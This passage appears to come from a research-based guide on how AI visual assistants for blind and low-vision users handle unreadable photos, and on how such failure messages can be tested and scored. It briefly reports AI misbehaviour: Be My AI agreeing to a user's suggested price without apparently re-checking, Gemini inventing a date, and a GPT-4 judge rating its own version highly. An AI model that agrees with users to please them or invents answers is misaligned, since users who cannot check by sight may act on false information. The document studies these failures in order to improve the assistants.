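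Typical facts can justify caution, but they can't justify reassurance. Suppose that someone with a cashew allergy photographs a jar of pesto and asks what is in it, and glare hides the ingredients. A misleading reply would be:

> "This is green pesto. It contains basil, olive oil, hard cheese and pine nuts."

Everything on that list is typical of pesto, so it sounds like the list on the jar. But manufacturers often use cashews as well as pine nuts, or instead of them. A safer reply uses general knowledge as a warning:

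> "I can read 'green pesto' on the front. Glare hides the ingredients list, so I don't know what is in this jar. Many pestos contain cashews, so it's safest not to eat this one until someone has checked the list. Scanning the barcode may bring up the ingredients."

In the safer reply, the assistant uses "I can read" only for words in the photo and says that the list is missing before mentioning other pestos. Adding "usually" to a typical fact is probably not enough by itself, since people in the 2017 caption experiment believed wrong captions despite much blunter warnings.

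When a user asks about a specific box of medicine and the assistant can't read the label in the photo, it should leave out the typical dose, because the number is what a listener will remember. If the user then asks for the usual dose, the assistant can answer that as a separate question, while making clear that it still hasn't read the label.

### Long replies that miss the user's aim

A model can easily describe the rest of the photo, but it often describes too much. Jingyi Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI for *Beyond Visual Perception* and collected 50 of the app's descriptions from participants and social media. One man complained that the app "loves to make general descriptions" without knowing what to focus on.

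In an exchange posted on X, a woman sent a photo of eggs in a frying pan. Be My AI described three eggs, one with a broken yolk. It mentioned a small piece of shell near that yolk only after she asked about shells. Six of the people interviewed had similar trouble with dials on washing machines and thermostats. For one of them, the app recognised a thermostat on the wall but gave neither its setting nor a way to change it. Another learned to ask what the arrow was pointing at.

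An extra detail doesn't help if it fits several of the possible answers. One woman wanted to use the picture on the box to find the centre piece of a nine-piece puzzle. Be My AI told her the piece was square, but so were many of the others, and she asked a relative instead.

In October, Mirchandani (2026) reported in *AI can describe a picture* on a University of Maryland study, which similarly found that Be My AI often gave blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they needed. This is almost certainly the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, most of whom work at Maryland and who published the same finding about the app earlier that year. Xie and colleagues, most of whom worked at Pennsylvania State University, recruited their own participants, so the two studies are separate and support each other.

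Two of the Maryland diarists would have preferred shorter replies. A woman looking for her TV remote wanted to hear only that it wasn't in the picture, so she could take the next photo sooner. A man checking his clothes before going out suggested a "hurry button" that would limit the reply to whether there was a stain.

*Audo-Sight* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Eight legally blind people compared a new assistant with GPT-5, preferring the new assistant's guidance in 62% of responses and GPT-5's in 15%. They found the new assistant's level of detail satisfactory, but its speed was a large part of the appeal, and its developers ran the comparison.

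Users sometimes welcome long descriptions. Of the 363 exchanges in the Maryland diaries, 38 ended after the first description, which had met the user's goal in nearly all of those cases. One woman was delighted to learn that another plane was parked beside hers. However, diarists were not in a hurry in about 85% of the exchanges, so the diaries may understate how much a long reply inconveniences someone in a hurry.

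For a failure message, the best approach is probably to state the failure first and add only details that could change what the user does next. The woman with the missing remote could have heard:

> "The remote isn't in this photo. It shows the left half of the sofa and the floor in front."

The second sentence is useful because she learns from it which places she has already covered. The assistant can leave out the colour of the cushions unless she asks.

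### Checking by touch, sound and smell

Blind people already check AI output in ways that don't need sight. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed could partly tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. Another heard an app describe a packet as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but could feel three corn cobs under the cellophane. A third was looking for a lavender shirt and doubted the app's description, "light blue", because the material felt like that of the lavender shirt.

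These people succeeded because they knew the objects. An assistant can suggest such a check to others, but only if the possible answers would feel, sound or smell different. Smelling a jar will show whether it holds instant coffee or gravy granules, but shaking a can won't distinguish kidney beans from black beans, and touch usually won't reveal a printed date.

The assistant should never suggest smelling or tasting something that could be a medicine or a cleaning product. Smell also cannot show that food is free of an allergen, and some food that smells fine is unsafe to eat.

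Sometimes a garbled reading is enough for the user. One participant heard "Heetos" and knew it meant Cheetos. Another was so used to hearing web addresses end in "dot corn" instead of "dot com" that they corrected them automatically. If an assistant can make out most of a name, reading out the fragment may help more than abstaining, as long as it mentions that some letters are unclear. This doesn't work for doses or prices, because a number with a wrong digit still sounds plausible.

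### Barcode readers and other apps

A barcode reader looks up the number under the bars in a database and reads out the matching product. It can identify a can whose name is unreadable, and some databases also hold ingredients or cooking instructions. But an ordinary shop barcode is the same on every can of a product, so scanning it won't reveal a particular can's expiry date, and an assistant that suggests a scan for that purpose wastes the user's time.

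The database may also lack the product. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study bought imported drinks and snacks from a small Mexican shop, and could spend about six minutes finding a barcode that Seeing AI then failed to recognise. A respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey had similar trouble with packages from discount stores such as Aldi. For an imported or own-brand product, the assistant should therefore mention that the scan may find nothing. If the photo shows the barcode, the assistant can also describe where it is so that the user doesn't have to search for it.

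Switching to another reading tool sometimes works, though it didn't always give participants an answer. When Seeing AI's document mode reported that no image was visible, one participant tried its short-text mode, which recognised the text. Another used both the app and a portable scanner to read letters from college.

Users may also contest an answer within the same app. Participants in a study by Alharbi and colleagues wanted direct ways to challenge and refine results. They disagreed about confidence ratings. Some thought the ratings would let them discard poor results quickly, while others thought they would interrupt their work.

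In one Be My AI exchange, the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90. The user asked whether it was actually $69.99, and the app agreed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had checked the photo again. Asking it to read the price digit by digit, without suggesting an answer, would have been a better test. When a user objects, the assistant should read out the exact characters it can see and say so if they don't answer the question.

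### When to hand over to a person

An AI assistant should offer human help when a mistake could do serious harm and the user has no other reliable check, when the user needs continuous guidance with the camera, or when the question depends on someone's judgement or expertise. Eight of the 14 people Xie and colleagues interviewed turned to human assistants when they couldn't get the camera into position. Two of the Maryland diarists preferred sighted help with identifying medicines.

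The survey by the American Foundation for the Blind supports extra caution when the stakes are high. Among its 290 blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions, 61 (21%) reported that an AI mistake had harmed them, compared with 9% of sighted users. The 21% is the share of people ever harmed, so it doesn't show how often the tools make mistakes. One respondent avoided serious errors on a tax form only by checking the AI's information with a person. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users may suffer more harm because they can't check by eye and some use the tools for financial or medical information.

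The help a user needs depends on why the photo failed. If the assistant has a tentative reading, such as "13 or 18 March" for the date on a carton, it can send the photo and the reading to a sighted person to check. Xie and colleagues expect checking a description to be quicker than writing one from scratch. But if the date is on the other side of the carton, a helper who gets the same photo can't read it either, so the user needs someone in the room or on a video call.

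The choice of helper also matters. A volunteer can read out a printed dose, but a pharmacist is the right person to ask whether to take it. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research in which even Aira's professional interpreters sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge for a task.

A good handover also saves the user from starting again. After several failed photos of a medicine box, the assistant could reply:

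> "I still can't read the dose, and a guess could be dangerous. Would you like to call a volunteer? You can tell them you need the printed dose and that it isn't on the front or back of the box."

### Privacy, waiting and independence

Blind users may not want another person to read their letters. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of those who used AI descriptions preferred an AI tool to a human reader for sensitive information, provided the tool didn't save or share the images. If the tool shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users, most but not all of whom were blind or had low vision, still preferred the AI.

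So neither a person nor an AI tool is always more private. An assistant that offers to pass a bank letter to a person should state who will see it, and the user also needs to know what happens to photos that stay with the AI. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) gives the full results of the same survey, which covered 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 without. A significant majority of the disabled participants considered privacy at least as important as the efficiency and independence that AI gives them.

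An app could hide some details before a helper sees the photo. Stony Brook Medicine's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025) describes FiG-Priv, a method that conceals only high-risk information such as account numbers. A volunteer could still read out the amount due on a bill, but this wouldn't help someone who needs the account number. In a blurred photo, software may also fail to hide a number that a person can still read. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants had a simpler solution for utility bills. The participant asked their father where to point the camera so that it showed the amount but not the account number, then used the app for each new bill.

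The user may also have to wait for human help, so the assistant shouldn't promise a quick answer unless the service gives an estimate. If nobody is available, it can suggest something safe to do in the meantime, such as putting the pesto back in the fridge unopened.

Handing users over to a person too readily would also take away much of what they value in these apps. Seven of Xie and colleagues' participants valued follow-up questions because these let them find things out without relying on others. Yet asking a person doesn't always feel like a loss of independence. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees would casually ask a paratransit driver what colour a shirt was, to check an app's answer.

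The user should decide whether to involve someone else. Xie and colleagues propose that Be My AI could redirect questions about people's identity, such as their age or gender, to sighted assistants instead of declining them. Sighted assistants could give better answers, but an automatic transfer might send a private photo to a stranger before the user agrees. An AI assistant should ask first, and if the user says no, it should help them learn what they can from the photo and their other senses.

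## Testing whether failure messages work

A failure message works if it helps the user get a correct answer, or saves them from taking photos that can't provide it, without leading them to act on a wrong answer. Testing this takes two stages. First, people check an assistant's replies to a collection of photos taken by blind people. Those photos can't be retaken, so in the second stage blind people follow the assistant's advice while photographing real objects.

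### Choosing the photos

Test photos should come from ordinary use and include ones that look unusable. Researchers often remove such photos so they can tell whether an answer is right. Garg and colleagues kept only product photos that most crowd workers could caption. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) studied descriptions for pedestrians and kept only scenes that were clear to sighted annotators and contained at least five detectable objects.

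The discarded photos matter most for testing failure messages. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging, of which only 46% were legible. A test without the other 54% would measure how well an assistant reads medicine labels, but not what it tells a user whose photo of a label is illegible.

The photos should also be new to the models. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested nine open models on VizWiz questions. The two with the highest scores, 75.6% and 72.2%, had VizWiz questions in their training data, and the next best scored 65.1%. Some of that lead may come from having trained on the collection.

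Testers should ask questions in the languages that users speak. When the researchers translated 500 of the questions into 34 languages, the top model's score fell from 75.6% to 16.9%. In one example, a question in English got the correct title of a book, but the same question in Greek got the reply that it could not be answered. That reply might have led a Greek speaker to keep photographing a cover that was already readable.

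### Labelling answerability

At least five people should examine each photo, with time to enlarge it. Each should write down the answer or explain why there isn't one. The tester should keep every response, because a majority label can omit details that some people saw. For example, a VizWiz photo of a pink bottle has the majority label "unanswerable". Several crowd workers wrote "unsuitable", but others wrote "lotion", and one wrote "hand holding product". A describer working for Huh and colleagues could see that the product was made by Avon.

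The tester can then report separate results for photos that nearly all annotators found answerable, photos that nearly all found unanswerable, and photos on which they disagreed. An abstention in the last group shouldn't count as simply right or wrong.

Annotators should also separate "I can't see it" from "I can see it but don't know what it is". Huh and colleagues found that describers sometimes declined to answer because they didn't know what the object was, though a model might recognise it. Annotators should note which flaw hides the answer before they read any of the assistant's replies, so that a plausible explanation doesn't influence them.

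### Labelling what each sentence does

A tester can use the eight roles from VizWiz-LF to count how many replies contain a reason or a suggestion. A model can do much of the labelling, but it labels some roles more accurately than others. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Role | GPT-4 against the majority of three people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | 0.86 | 0.80 |
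| Answer | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Answer failure | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Auxiliary information | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Explanation | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Auxiliary failure | 0.18 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 also scored only 0.40 on confirmations, which people found hard to agree on too. Its score for suggestions doesn't prove that it labelled them better than people, because a majority label is more reliable than one person's. Individual people scored 0.90 against the majority, but that figure is slightly too high because each person's own label counted towards the majority.

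The 0.18 for auxiliary failure is a rough estimate. The role made up less than 0.5% of labels in the replies from GPT-4V, Gemini and the describers, so the 180 replies that people labelled probably contained only a few cases. But mistaking an auxiliary failure for an answer failure can distort the results. For example, if someone asks what colour a shirt is, the assistant might reply, "It's green, but I can't read the logo." The remark about the logo is an auxiliary failure. If GPT-4 labels it as an answer failure, the whole reply counts as an abstention, even though the user got the answer.

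A sensible compromise is to have a current model label every sentence, then have people check each one it marks as a failure or an explanation, plus a random sample of the rest. They should also mark which suggestions are retake requests, since the suggestion label also covers other advice.

### Checking the stated cause

Annotators can correctly label a sentence as an explanation even if it is false. So for each explanation, they should also record whether it names the flaw in the photo that hides the answer, a real flaw that doesn't hide it, or a flaw that isn't there. They should separately record replies that give no cause.

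Existing crowd labels aren't precise enough for this. Garg and colleagues found that two workers' votes were a good guide to blur and bad framing but not to rotation, so two of the researchers relabelled rotation themselves. They counted a product as rotated if it was more than 45 degrees from its natural position. Crowd labels also list all the flaws in a photo without showing which one hides the date.

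A tester who has the object can get stronger evidence by taking a second photo. For example, if an assistant says glare is hiding the print on a can, the tester can block the reflection and take another photo without moving the phone or the can. If the print becomes readable, the explanation was probably right.

Annotators shouldn't know which assistant wrote a reply. When Garg and colleagues judged product descriptions, they hid the model names and flaw labels and shuffled the photos. Their agreement on 200 practice descriptions was 0.859, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

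### Why word overlap gives the wrong ranking

Automatic scoring is cheaper, and many studies compare each reply with a reference answer written by a person. With ROUGE, the usual score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose that the reference is "lentil soup":

| Reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Lentil soup." | 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) | 1.00 |
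| "Tomato soup." | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) | 0.50 |
| "It's lentil soup. The date is blurred, so I can't read the day." | 2 × 2 / (2 + 13) | 0.27 |

The wrong answer scores almost twice as high as the correct answer with an explanation, because the explanation makes the reply longer without adding any matching words.

Huh and colleagues found the same problem in a sample of 360 replies. They compared ROUGE scores with GPT-4's ratings of each reply's accuracy, based on the question, the reference answer and the reply. Both methods use VizWiz's short reference answers.

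| Replies from | Average length in words | ROUGE | ROUGE, answer sentences only | Model-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 73 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Gemini | 16 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Describers | 41 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Length could explain most of the gap in ROUGE. The reference answers average 1.7 words, so a 73-word reply that contained every reference word would still score only 2 × 1.7 / (1.7 + 73), or 0.05. A 16-word reply that did so would score 0.19. These estimates are rough because lengths vary a lot, but they are very close to the actual scores.

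ROUGE is even less useful when the photo doesn't show the answer. The reference answer for the non-dairy cheese question was the single word "unanswerable". GPT-4V's apology for the blur, Gemini's invented date and the describer's "not visible" share no words with that reference, so all three would score zero.

The preference for short replies also conflicts with what blind people want. In a small survey by Huh and colleagues, eight blind and low-vision people preferred the describers' long replies to the crowd workers' short ones 75% of the time. They tended to favour the short ones only for questions about a single attribute, such as the colour of a T-shirt.

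The model-based judge, GPT-4, put Gemini last, as did sighted people who rated correctness while looking at the photos. The judge's scores correlated modestly with people's ratings of correctness (0.34 to 0.46, depending on the reference), but better than ROUGE scores did (0.05 to 0.22). GPT-4 also rated GPT-4V, a version of itself, above the human describers, so a judge from a different developer would be safer.

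Garg and colleagues rejected model-based judges for their study because they may accept small but important mistakes, such as confusing Coke Zero with Diet Coke. The judge in VizWiz-LF also never received the photo, so it could not check whether a thumb was covering the date unless the reference mentioned the thumb.

Scoring only the answer sentences removes most of the penalty for length, but it also leaves out the explanations and advice that the tester wants to assess. A better reference answer for a failed photo would list the true cause of the failure and at least one next step that would work. The judge could then mark each of these separately, and people could check a sample of the marks.

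### What sighted annotators can judge

Kim and colleagues first had eight blind and low-vision people rate descriptions of streets and rooms over two rounds. The first round covered fear, conciseness, overall quality, whether participants could act on the description, and whether it contained enough information. To get many more ratings, the researchers then recruited 25 sighted annotators.

Sighted people can't report a blind person's fear, so Kim and colleagues replaced the question about fear with checks for hazards and invented details. They also replaced the question about acting on the description with checks on whether its directions and distances were correct. Sighted annotators can check a failure message in the same way, for example by confirming that the date is on another side or that moving the phone left would bring it into view. They can also spot advice that requires sight,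 such as a description in the study that told the user to "look both ways" before crossing.

A correct direction may still be hard to follow. A sighted annotator can confirm that tilting a can would remove the glare, but only blind users can show whether "tilt it slightly" produces the right movement, whether they notice a warning, and whether they find the reply too long. Kim and colleagues had the sighted annotators rate sufficiency and conciseness, but the annotators had no single standard to apply because the blind participants had disagreed about how much detail they wanted.

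Another part of the study suggests that sighted people are poor at guessing what blind people want. Annotators judged whether a blind person would be likely to make a particular request, such as asking how to enter a certain shop. They typically accepted between 60% and 80% of the requests, and two annotators agreed on about 62%. If both had accepted 70% at random, they would have agreed on 58%.

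Software that compares text directly with a photo isn't a substitute either. CLIPScore, a widely used measure of how well a caption matches an image, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings on one set of ordinary captions, but −0.02 with the blind participants' preferences. Those preferences came from very few people and were about getting around, so the result may differ for failure messages, but it is a good reason to check such a score before relying on it.

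### Testing retakes with blind users

A search of mainly 2025 and 2026 papers found no study of how often people who followed an assistant's retake advice got a photo that answered their question. The closest result concerns framing. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype that helps blind sellers photograph products by announcing where the item is in the frame. When four blind or low-vision people used it, the item was on average 46 pixels from the centre of the picture, compared with 123 for Seeing AI and 127 for an iPad's ordinary camera. This shows better aim, but not whether the photos could answer a question.

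A direct test would use objects chosen so that the experimenter already knows the answers to the questions. A blind participant photographs one and asks the assistant a question about it. If the assistant asks for another photo, the participant follows its advice without help. The experimenter then records separately whether the new photo shows the answer and whether the assistant reads it correctly, because good advice can produce a readable photo that the assistant misreads. Some objects should have no readable answer, such as a packet with its date rubbed off, to test whether the assistant stops asking for photos when another one wouldn't help.

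Users can't always tell whether an exchange succeeded, so an experimenter needs to confirm it. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues report that participants judged 83% of the exchanges in the Be My AI diaries successful, but someone who believes a wrong date will count that as a success too. *Sighted by Default* (2025) provides a useful model from a different task, finding places and objects. In its 243 trials, an attempt counted as successful only if an experimenter confirmed that the participant had reached the target in time. Two annotators also counted replies with visual language that the user couldn't act on, such as "look at" or a description by colour alone. A tester could likewise count retake requests that tell people to check the screen.

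The test also needs a comparison, since many second photos succeed without good advice. The tester could randomly assign one of three messages to each failed photo: a bare statement that the assistant can't answer, a request for a clearer picture, or a specific instruction. Participants in the VisionPal study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted specific instructions, such as to keep the phone in place and turn an upside-down receipt.

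If retakes succeed 50% of the time after a general request and 70% of the time after a specific instruction, a study would need roughly 90 retakes for each type of message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each person contributed several, because one person's attempts tend to be alike. Ten participants with a few objects each wouldn't be enough.

### Scoring two assistants on 100 questions

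To compare assistants, the tester has to weigh wrong answers against abstentions. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) proposed a score for this called Effective Reliability. A right answer earns up to 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and an abstention earns 0. The researchers tried values of 1, 10 and 100 for c.

Suppose blind people ask two assistants the same 100 questions about photos, and 70 of the photos show enough to answer the question. These numbers are invented.

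| Outcome | Cautious assistant | Bold assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 45 | 60 |
| Wrong answer although the photo held the right one | 2 | 5 |
| Invented answer when the photo held none | 3 | 10 |
| Needless abstention | 23 | 5 |
| Correct abstention | 27 | 20 |

The cautious assistant gives 5 wrong answers and the bold one gives 15. If each wrong answer loses c points, their total scores are 45 − 5c and 60 − 15c, which are equal when c is 1.5. The next table shows how the ranking changes with c and with what else the tester counts.

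| What the score counts | c | Cautious assistant | Bold assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | 1 | 40 | **45** |
| Right and wrong answers | 2 | **35** | 30 |
| Right and wrong answers | 10 | **−5** | −90 |
| Also needless abstentions | 2 | 23.5 | **27.5** |
| Also retakes | 2 | **33.1** | 27.5 |

If each wrong answer loses 10 points, both assistants score worse than one that abstains on every question and gets 0. The tester can correct this by also deducting, say, 0.5 points for each needless abstention. Abstaining on everything would then score −35, below the cautious assistant's −16.5. If a wrong answer loses only 2 points, the same deduction puts the bold assistant ahead, because it abstained needlessly only five times.

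The last row adds one retake after each correct abstention. The tester deducts 0.2 points per retake for the user's time and effort, and adds 1 point if the retake leads to a right answer. The cautious assistant gives specific directions, and 15 of its 27 retakes succeed, which adds 15 − 5.4, or 9.6 points. The bold assistant asks for a clearer image, and only 4 of its 20 retakes succeed, so its score does not change. The cautious assistant needs at least 10 successful retakes to regain the lead. If a second photo led to a wrong answer, the tester would deduct c for that as well.

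The tester also needs verified answers. Whitehead and colleagues gave a reply partial credit if it matched even one of ten human answers, and applied the penalty only if it matched none. For the blurred shoes in VizWiz, both "vans" and "keds" would earn credit, although at least one must be wrong.

A single value of c also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. An AI tool identified a lotion for one of Garg and colleagues' survey respondents but got the variety wrong, and the lotion left a white cast on her skin. Another tool confused canned pears with canned peaches, to which the respondent's husband was very allergic. Both tools got the general type of product right, but the second mistake could have been fatal.

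The tester should therefore set a penalty for a mistake on each question, with advice from blind users, before anyone sees the replies. Suppose that two of the cautious assistant's five wrong answers are about medicines and lose 50 points each, while every other mistake by either assistant loses 1. Counting only right and wrong answers, the cautious assistant would score −58 and the bold one 45. Because two replies would decide the ranking, the tester should include many more medicine questions and report their results separately. Such questions are not rare, since 39 of the 86 survey respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI to read a medicine label.
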